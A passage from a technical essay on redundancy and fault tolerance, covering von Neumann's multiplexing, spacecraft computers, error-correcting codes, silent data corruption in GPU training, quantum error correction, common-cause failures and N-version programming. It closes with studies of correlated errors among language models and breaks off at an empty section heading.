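His second scheme, multiplexing, removes the dependence on any single gate by replacing each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are on and no if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

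A bank of N gates replaces each gate, and each gate in the bank takes one wire from each incoming bundle. This stage does the logic, but it can also spread errors. If 3% of the wires in each of two bundles are wrong, nearly 6% of the output wires can be wrong, even before the gates add errors of their own.

A restoring stage therefore follows. In its simplest form, it splits each wire into three, shuffles the copies, and feeds them in threes into majority gates. If a fraction α of the wires was wrong before this stage, about 3α² − 2α³ are wrong after it, so 6% becomes about 1%. The shuffle is essential because the three copies of a wire are all right or all wrong together, so a vote among them would change nothing.

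For his calculations, von Neumann used a gate that outputs no only when both its inputs are yes. Engineers now call it a NAND gate and can build any logic circuit from it alone. Because the gate inverts its input, restoring a signal takes two banks of N gates. Together with the N gates that do the computation, this means each original gate becomes 3N gates.

The design works only if ε is below about 0.0107, or one error in 93 operations. A thick enough bundle can then make malfunctions as rare as anyone wants. If ε is higher, adding wires cannot reduce the chance of malfunction below a fixed level. The threshold is specific to this design, and later theorists found limits for others.

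The table gives von Neumann's estimates for gates that err once in 200 operations. Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, recalculated the estimates from one of von Neumann's formulas and got somewhat higher values.

| Wires per bundle | Malfunction probability, von Neumann | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
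| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

By this estimate, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in 2.7% of operations, which is worse than the 0.5% error rate of a single gate. Von Neumann then considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. It would perform 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in that time, so each operation could fail with a probability of at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. That requires bundles of about 14,000 wires, and at three gates per wire, the computer would need 105 million gates instead of 2,500. He called the method impractical for the technology of his day.

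Most of those wires are needed to make the machine reliable at all. Adding 25% more would make errors about 1,600 times rarer, and von Neumann's estimates for very different requirements were all near 20,000 wires. He thought such numbers might be reasonable for the brain, whose parts are tiny and plentiful. But in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with the results because they required far too many neurons, and better ones than he could expect in real brains.

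Von Neumann's design needed 5,000 neurons per bank, which McCulloch attributed partly to using gates with only two inputs. McCulloch's colleague Leo Verbeek connected every incoming wire to every neuron in a bank and needed only 10 neurons per bank. This saves neurons but requires many more connections to each one.

The assumed error rate was also very pessimistic for electronics. At that rate, a 2,500-tube machine without protection would have made 2.5 million errors a second, too many for it to be usable.

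### Redundancy in two spacecraft

Spacecraft designers start with much better parts and use a few copies of each. The Saturn rockets' computer had three copies of each module. The Space Shuttle's designers had to use off-the-shelf computers, so they duplicated whole machines, which also saved them the cost of developing special circuits.

As Sklaroff described the design in 1976, the Shuttle had five identical computers. Four ran the same flight-critical program on the same inputs, and the fifth did less critical work. The four sent separate commands to the actuators that moved the control surfaces. Inside each actuator, four hydraulic channels pushed against one another, so three good ones could overpower a bad one, and a pressure sensor then took the bad one out of use. Because hydraulic force decided the vote, there was no single electronic voter whose failure could corrupt the result.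 A faulty computer could therefore send bad commands for a while without doing harm, which gave the others time to identify it by comparing sums of their outputs.

Orion, the capsule that carried the Artemis II crew, has four flight computer modules. Each module is a pair of processors that check each other, so eight processors run the flight software in parallel, according to *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), a blog post that quotes an article by Logan Kugler. If the two processors in a module disagree, the module stops all its outputs. According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, it then resets, relearns the spacecraft's position from the other modules and rejoins them, all within 22 seconds.

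A module that goes silent can't send the others wrong results, so in principle one working module is enough. Suppose each processor fails on 1% of missions and the two in a pair never make the same mistake at the same time. All four pairs would fail about once in 6 million missions. The same eight processors in a simple majority vote would lose their majority about once in 1.5 million.

NASA doesn't give the mass, power or cost of these computers, but the number of copies gives a rough idea. Eight processors do the computing of one and draw roughly eight times the power. The data network is triply redundant. A ninth machine, a backup of a different type, runs software that a separate team wrote, so NASA had to pay for a second flight program as well as more hardware. The Shuttle also carried three inertial measurement units, two radar altimeters and four sets of air-data sensors, all of which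 had to be bought, wired, tested and lifted into orbit.

### Failures that redundancy adds

A single voter is in series with the units it checks, so if it fails, the system fails. In the earlier example, a majority vote among three units that were each 99% reliable failed 0.03% of the time. A voter that fails 0.1% of the time raises this to 0.13%, and one that fails 1% of the time makes the triple slightly less reliable than a single unit.

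Extra copies can also spread a failure. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a clock that drives many tripled modules. If the clock is also tripled, without voters, the failure of one clock disables one module in every trio, and all the remaining modules must then work. In their example, three clocks were better than one for short missions, but a single clock was better once a mission lasted more than about a fifth of the mean life of the modules taken together without redundancy.

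The Shuttle's computers had to stay synchronised, because small differences in timing or data could make healthy computers produce different outputs. They also needed extra circuits to identify a faulty computer, and a fault in those circuits could make a healthy computer look faulty. Sklaroff's solution was a program in each computer that tested the circuits.

After two failures, the remaining two computers could no longer settle a disagreement by majority vote. Sklaroff calculated that if the crew removed the faulty one only half the time, two computers would be no more reliable than one. If the crew always removed the faulty one, the chance of losing the whole set would be 5.5 times lower.

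Repairs carry a similar risk. The triple whose crew replaces failed units in ten hours has a mean life of 17,500 hours. If the crew shuts down a healthy unit by mistake in one repair in 100, the mean life falls to about 11,700 hours, because each such mistake immediately leaves the triple without a majority.

Leaving computers out of service after a fault raises the risk of losing the whole set. On the Shuttle, many faults were expected to be transient, and a restart could clear them. If transient faults were twice as common as permanent ones, never restarting computers would lose the whole set 16 times as often as always restarting them. But adding a computer back during launch or landing would have been complicated, so the designers left restarts to the crew during quiet periods in orbit. Sklaroff estimated that this policy would lose the set only 1.6 times as often as restarting at every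 opportunity.

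## Error-correcting codes and computing on faulty hardware

Protecting a file with two extra copies triples the amount of data. An error-correcting code instead adds a smaller number of check bits, each of which covers many data bits. Codes work well for stored and transmitted data because the correct output is the same as the input. They are much harder to apply to a calculation, whose output is meant to differ from its input.

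### Finding a flipped bit

The simplest check is a parity bit, which the sender sets so that a group of bits contains an even number of 1s. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd. The receiver then knows that the group contains an error, but not which bit is wrong. In 1950 Richard Hamming of Bell Telephone Laboratories, frustrated with an unreliable punched-card reader, found a way to locate the error by checking the parity of overlapping groups.

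Hamming's (7,4) code puts four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even.

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

To send 1001, the sender fills the data positions with 1, 0, 0 and 1. Groups 1 and 2 already have two 1s each, so their check bits are 0. Group 4 has only one, so its check bit is 1. The full word is 0011001.

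If position 6 flips, the word arrives as 0011011. Group 1 still has two 1s, but groups 2 and 4 now have three each, so their checks fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error, and the receiver flips that bit back. This works for all seven positions because each belongs to a different combination of groups. If two bits flip, however, the sum gives the position of a third bit that was correct, and flipping it adds another error.

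Three check bits for four data bits is an overhead of 75%, but the overhead falls as words get longer. A 64-bit word needs only seven check bits, because seven checks have 128 possible outcomes, enough to identify which of the 71 data and check bits is wrong or show that none is. Computer memory commonly adds an eighth check bit that covers the whole word. One flipped bit makes the total number of 1s odd. Two flipped bits leave it even but make other checks fail, so the memory can report a double error instead of miscorrecting it.

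Eight check bits add 12.5% to 64 bits of data. If each bit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between reads, an unprotected word is wrong about once in 16,000 reads. A protected word has two flips about once in 390 million reads.

### Shannon's limit

On a channel that flips 1% of bits at random, sending each bit three times and taking a majority vote adds 200% to the traffic and still gets about 3 bits in 10,000 wrong. Sending more copies reduces the errors further but adds more traffic. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that the overhead doesn't have to keep growing as the reliability target rises. With long enough blocks, a code can in principle reach any target short of perfection with about 9% extra traffic.

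| Method | Extra bits | Chance that four data bits arrive with an error |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 3.9% |
| Hamming (7,4) | 75% | 0.20% |
| Three copies | 200% | 0.12% |
| Five copies | 400% | 0.004% |
| Very long codes | About 9% | As low as the sender wants |

The 9% comes from counting the possible patterns of errors. In a very long block of n bits, the share that flips is very close to 1%. The number of ways to choose which bits flip is about 2^(nH), where

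H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the chance that a bit flips. At p = 0.01, H is 0.081, so the receiver needs about 81 check bits in every 1,000 transmitted bits to work out which pattern occurred. The other 919 bits carry data, and 81/919 is 8.8%. With fewer check bits than this, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare.

Long blocks help because the number of flipped bits varies less relative to its average, just as a firm with many projects can share a small reserve. If 1% of bits flip on average, a code for blocks of 1,000 bits should allow for perhaps 20 flips, twice the average. For blocks of a million bits, allowing for 3% more than the average is nearly always enough.

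Coding data in long blocks adds delay and makes decoding harder. The receiver has to wait for the whole block, which takes a second if the block has a million bits and the channel carries a million bits a second. It can't feasibly compare what arrived with every valid block, because even 1,000 data bits allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Shannon proved that good codes exist but didn't give a practical way to decode them. Engineers later found codes that come close to his limit and are practical to decode.

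### Why calculations cost more

Suppose a processor holds 1001 and 0011 in Hamming's code, as 0011001 and 1000011, and has to find the positions where both original words have a 1. The right answer is 0001. Comparing the encoded words bit by bit in the same way gives 0000001, whose data bits are correct. But all three checks fail, so the corrector flips position 7 and changes the answer to 0000, even though nothing malfunctioned. The processor could decode the words first, but then nothing would protect them during the calculation. The correcting circuits can also fail, which is the problem von Neumann tried to solve with his bundles of wires.

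In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gács (1986) reports that von Neumann's approach replaces a circuit of n perfect parts with one of order n log n unreliable parts. Storing data requires less redundancy. A 1968 design by Taylor stores K bits using a number of unreliable parts proportional to K, even though the parts that correct errors are unreliable too.

Dobrushin and Ortyukov studied upper and lower bounds on this overhead. The logarithm is unavoidable for some functions, such as finding whether n bits contain an odd number of 1s, where a mistake about any single input makes the answer wrong. In rough outline, if k gates read an input and each errs with probability ε, all of them misread it with probability εᵏ. With a million inputs and gates that err once in 200 operations, three gates per input leave a 12% chance that some input is misread by all its gates. Four reduce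 the chance to 0.06%. To keep this chance fixed as n grows, k has to grow with log n.

Von Neumann relied on random shuffling between his banks of gates. Pippenger later replaced the shuffling with an explicit wiring pattern that uses three-input majority gates, according to *Oversquashing in GNNs through the lens of information contraction and graph expansion* (2022). But Gács points out that such patterns need longer wires as the machine grows, and long wires fail more often. His own design is a row of identical cells that communicate only with their neighbours. It can run any calculation reliably, but the extra space and time grow as a power of the logarithm.

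No amount of redundancy can make a circuit reliable if its gates are too noisy. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) cites Evans and Schulman's proof that reliable computation is impossible when gates with k inputs err with probability above (1 − 1/√k)/2. For two-input gates the limit is 14.6%, above the 1.07% that von Neumann's bundles could tolerate.

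### Processors that miscalculate silently

Commercial processors avoid most of this overhead because their gates rarely make errors. Codes protect their memory, but their arithmetic circuits usually have much less protection. A defective circuit can therefore return a wrong number without a crash or a warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta found it on about 1 in 1,000 machines, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026).

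Training a large AI model takes thousands of graphics processors working together for weeks. Each step starts from the results of the last, so one wrong value can affect all later steps. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes detection software that ran at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a single GPU would have an incident about once in 220 years, but a cluster of 10,000 would have one every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused visible failures, so a company that counts only crashes would miss most of them.

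Screening chips before deployment misses many defective ones. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that standard synthetic tests missed over 60% of defective devices. Some chips produced wrong results only for particular operations and ranges of numbers. Only a quarter of the faults appeared during testing before deployment, and 40% surfaced around a year into service, so discarding chips that fail early can't remove all the faulty ones.

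Memory codes don't catch these faults either, because they protect whatever number the processor sends to memory, even if it is wrong. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic gates and found that faults that flipped bits in a result usually flipped more than one. Lei and colleagues also found one case in which an error-correcting code missed a single flipped bit in memory that it should have caught.

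Repeating every calculation would double the amount of computation, but matrix multiplication, which dominates AI training, can be checked with much less. If C = A × B, the row sums of C should equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, computing C takes 64 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the check takes 16 million. Row sums stay valid through matrix multiplication, unlike Hamming's checks on the two words above.

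Rounding complicates these checks, because training often stores numbers to only two or three significant digits, so the sums rarely match exactly even on fault-free chips. Lei and colleagues compute the checksums at higher precision, then repeat suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. They also compare results that the training software already computes twice to save memory, and this caught 12 of the 18 incidents. Checking every matrix multiplication slowed training by a little over 2%. In production they check only a sample, which reduces the slowdown to 0.86% but misses some errors.

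Meta also has GPUs on the same machine vote to find a faulty one, as *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes. Meta's checks caught more than twice as much silent corruption as the chip vendor's tool.

### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are probably the most expensive current case of computing on faulty hardware. They store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Even a good operation on two physical qubits fails about once in 1,000 tries, while many applications need fewer than one failure in 10 billion operations. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the data would disturb it. Engineers therefore spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and use extra qubits to measure parities, which reveal errors without revealing the data.

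Quantum computers also have an error threshold. In an October 2026 talk, *Quantum error correction gets real*, Preskill gave the main theorem. If errors are rare enough and nearly independent, a quantum computer of any size can be made reliable with an overhead that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the calculation's size. For the surface code, a widely used design, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) found a threshold of 0.7–0.8% error per operation in simulations.

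A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of errors that can turn one valid state into another. Below the threshold, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold. Raising d by 2 divides logical errors by p_th/p, known as the suppression factor. Hardware with errors at half the threshold gains a factor of 2 from each such step, and hardware at a tenth of the threshold gains a factor of 10. But a surface code takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit, so each step also costs more than the last.

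In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI and collaborators measured a suppression factor of 2.14. Their distance-7 code used 101 qubits, including four that removed one kind of error, and failed in 0.143% of correction cycles. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it. By November 2025, Google had reduced the surface code's error rate to 0.077% per cycle, partly by having a machine-learning system continually adjust the controls, according to *Reinforcement Learning Control of Quantum Error Correction* (2025).

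The company Quantinuum then reported a much larger suppression factor on Helios, a computer that uses charged atoms as qubits. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) measured a factor of 12 with a different design, the colour code.

| Distance | Qubits, surface code | Qubits, colour code on Helios | Errors per million cycles on Helios |
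|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 49 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 97 | 73 | 5 |

The last figure is based on only 3 failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles. Even so, the suppression factor greatly affects how many physical qubits are needed. If Google's 2024 trend continued, an error rate of one in 10 billion per cycle would require distance 51, or about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. The Helios trend would reach the same rate at distance 17, with about 430 physical qubits per logical qubit. However, the decoding speeds that Lavasani and colleagues report imply that a Helios cycle takes milliseconds, compared with 1.1 microseconds on Google's chip.

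The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports Quantinuum's projection that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. This may be optimistic. The company's count of 37 physical qubits for its distance-7 code excludes the 36 that check for errors, and the projection may exclude such qubits too.

Denser codes are another way to cut the overhead. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a Helios experiment that stored two logical qubits in 20 physical qubits, plus those used for checking. The 20-qubit version had 4.5 times fewer errors per cycle than a 10-qubit version. Discarding the most doubtful 0.4% of runs lowered the rate to about 9 errors per million cycles, though with wide uncertainty.

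Most of these results are for memory, and reliable calculation is harder here too. At distance 5, Helios made about 70 errors per million logical two-qubit operations, nearly twice its rate per memory cycle. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) concludes from experiments on Google's Willow chip that memory tests alone can't predict how well logical operations will work.

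Some operations also need specially prepared quantum states, and making them could take up to 95% of a machine's capacity, according to earlier estimates. In October 2026, Google reported a method that cuts the errors in these states about 40-fold by discarding bad attempts, according to ETN's *Google kehittää kevyempää virheenkorjausta kvanttilaskentaan*. Google has not yet shown how many qubits this would save in a practical machine.

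The projections also assume that errors remain close to independent. When Google Quantum AI and collaborators tested a simpler code at distances up to 29, the error rate stopped falling at about one error in 10 billion cycles. Roughly once an hour, a burst of errors hit about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the team did not know why.

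## Why backups fail together

The bursts of errors on Google's quantum chip are an example of common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail from one shared cause. Similarly, a blown fuse stops every cellar pump on the same electrical circuit, whether there are two or twenty. Once shared causes account for most of the remaining failures, adding more copies improves reliability very little.

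### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s. Suppose a unit fails with probability q on each demand, meaning each occasion when someone needs it. A fraction β of its failures come from causes that disable every copy at once. The probability that all n copies fail is then roughly

P(all fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

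The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The table shows the formula's results for units that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

| Copies | Total failures per million demands, all independent | Total failures per million demands, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 100.8 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 100.0007 |

If 10% of failures are shared, two units fail together about once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. Adding a third copy prevents less than 1% of these joint failures. Cutting the shared fraction to 1% would help far more, reducing the original pair's joint failures to 11 in a million demands. Engineers reduce the shared fraction by giving the copies separate power supplies, rooms, manufacturers or maintenance crews.

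Redundancy can't cut failures by more than a factor of 1/β, however many copies a buyer adds. Each extra nine of reliability therefore costs the same amount only until shared causes account for most failures. It is also hard to measure β, because shared failures are rare. Engineers often rely on records of similar equipment or on judgement, and if they put β at half its true value, they will predict about half the true number of failures.

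### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. It carried two inertial units, one active and one on standby, to measure its motion for the main computer. The two units had identical hardware and ran the same navigation software, reused from the Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than its predecessor. A number that depended on this speed became too large for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. The standby unit shut down, and less than a tenth of a second later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard to one side, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

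According to the official inquiry, the designers made the units shut down after an error because they were thinking of random hardware faults. Shutting down is sensible when a healthy spare can take over, but here the spare had the same fault, so β was effectively 100% and a third identical unit would have shut down as well. Removing the code for the calculation that failed would have worked better than adding hardware, because Ariane 5 had no use for that calculation after lift-off.

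### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Protecting against a design fault requires backups with different designs. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a voter compares their outputs. Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed it in the 1970s as a software counterpart to triple modular redundancy. Airbus used two separate programs to control the wing flaps and slats of the A310, and the system disconnected itself if the programs disagreed. Swedish railways also used two separate programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

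In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and checked each program's 241 results per input against a well-tested reference program's.

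Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed about 1% of the tests, and the average was about 700 failures per million tests. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

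Chance explains failures shared by three or more versions even less well. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million tests. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed.

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the shared faults to the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. They also found that programs from the two universities failed together, so a common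 teacher could not explain the shared failures.

### The dispute

Avižienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practised it. They considered the programs too small, the testing inadequate and the student programmers' working methods too casual. In their own study, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. They thought a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson found.

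In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Different mistakes in different parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input, and their critics had not published the failure rates needed to check for this. The critics' 64-page specification had also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. In response to the complaint about casual students, Knight and Leveson pointed out that one Irvine programmer had more than ten years of professional experience, yet this programmer's program failed on some of the same inputs as one written by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

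The best evidence in the dispute came from a larger experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which 60 programmers at four universities produced 20 versions of an aerospace program. David Eckhardt of NASA led the team, which included Kelly, one of the critics, and used methods close to those the critics recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, the results also contradicted the assumption that the versions fail independently.

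Joseph had a better point about what counts as failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the versions were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. That is fair for a rocket that needs an answer immediately, but too harsh for a railway that can turn its signals red when the programs disagree, because there the dangerous case is two programs agreeing on the same wrong answer. However, when the researchers repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, the outcome did not change.

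Knight and Leveson claimed that a reliability estimate for N-version programming could be far too optimistic if it assumed that the versions fail independently. This matters most for aircraft systems that have to fail less than once in a billion hours. They never claimed that the technique was useless. Nobody on either side of the debate had shown that a better development process would remove the shared failures.

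### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer writes a program that fails on input x. Averaged over all inputs, one version fails with probability E[θ]. If two programmers work with no contact at all, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

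The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the programmers never influenced each other.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of programmers get each of those wrong, and nobody gets the others wrong. A single version then fails once in 1,000 inputs, and two versions fail together once in 10,000, the same as the two units in the beta-factor example. Unlike in that example, adding a third version reduces joint failures to once in 100,000 inputs, because 90% of programmers get each hard input right.

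Voting increases errors on any input that most programmers get wrong, as it does with hardware units that fail more than half the time, and larger committees increase them further. According to *Odds Law* (2026), the error rate of a very large committee approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programmers who use different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has difficulty θ_B(x), then

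P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here the last term can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. This is the argument for deliberately using different algorithms or development methods instead of relying on separate teams to differ by chance. But this requires knowing which methods have different weaknesses, and methods that look different may still have trouble with the same inputs. Using different methods also can't correct an error in a shared specification. For example, several programs that correctly followed the Mars Polar Lander's specification would all have shut off its engines too early.

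Using different versions still helps a lot even when their failures aren't independent. The table compares a single version with a majority vote of three, averaged over the possible groups in each experiment. The last row comes from a 2026 repeat with AI coding agents.

| Experiment | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 37 | 19 times |
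| NASA follow-up | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| Coding agents | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

If the versions in the first experiment had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million tests. A 19-fold improvement may still justify writing the program three times, but the buyer would have to compare it with the improvement from spending the same money on one program. Knight and Leveson knew of only one experiment that had made such a comparison. In that experiment, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused versions to fail together, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

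### Programs written by AI agents

The old objection to N-version programming was that N programs cost N times as much to write, but AI agents have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used such agents to repeat the 1986 experiment. It combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the original specification, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

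On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of about 4 is misleadingly low next to the students' ratio of 10, because one very poor version failed 10,469 times and its chance overlaps with the others account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Within each language, the observed number was 17 to 155 times the expected number.

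Nearly all the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Most of the 21 versions that failed at least once failed on the same 419 inputs, including versions written by different agents in different languages.

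Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method, but much of the gain came from outvoting the one poor version. Without it, the average single version would have failed 173 times. In nearly a third of the possible groups, two of the three versions shared the geometry mistake, so voting could not remove it. A buyer could also have tested the 48 versions further and picked one of the 27 that never failed, but would have needed a trusted reference program to do so.

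### Language models that give the same wrong answers

A company that asks models from different developers may not get independent opinions, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

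The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, this would have happened to 0.3%. Good recruiters would also tend to agree, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between applicants. But if one model underrates an applicant, applying elsewhere helps less than one would expect from the number of firms.

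A vote among models can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

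Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but this is true only in comparison with the best model. The average model scored about 75%, so someone who didn't know which model to trust would have gained nearly ten percentage points by using the vote. If 15 models of average accuracy had failed independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors explain most of the gap between that figure and the vote's actual accuracy. The vote scored lower than Gemini partly because it gave the weakest models, which scored below 60%, the same weight as the strongest.

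At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this overstates the group's knowledge, because with four options, at least one model will often guess correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, asked a group of models 79 science questions in two formats. Every question got a correct answer from at least one model in the multiple-choice format, but 10 got none when the models had to write their own answers.

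Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. No vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted that all would fail on only about 2%. Chen explains the gap with the same two terms as the beta-factor formula, one for problems that defeat every model and one for separate errors that coincide. Only the second term shrinks as models are added. The estimate is rough because it is based on 17 problems.

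For questions with numerical answers, people often average several estimates so that high and low errors cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to estimation problems from 15 models. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. The mean squared error after averaging N answers from one model is

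μ² + A + B/N

where μ is the model's overall bias, A is the variance of the error that all its answers to a question share, and B is the variance among its answers to the same question. Averaging reduces only the last term. In the median model, A made up 91% of the variance, so a team of 30 copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. Letting the copies debate removed most of their disagreement but hardly changed A.

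Teams of five different models with similar accuracy made 6.6% fewer errors than teams that each used copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models were small and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning, so larger models might behave differently.

### Choosing models to combine

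The statistics of voting show why correlation matters so much. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, n voters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, *Odds Law* calculates, 1,000 voters are worth only about ten. Chen measured average correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between the errors of 15 current models, which would make even a very large committee worth only two or three independent voters. This formula describes how much the vote varies, not how often the majority is right, so it can't replace a test of the actual committee.

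Accuracy matters as well as independence. When Chen formed every group of three from the 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member on hard questions. Among models of similar accuracy, three different ones beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. A combination that learns how much weight to give each model can make better use of the differences between them. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), such a combination of 15 models tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and a model's weight had almost no relationship to its accuracy.

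### Where the shared errors come from

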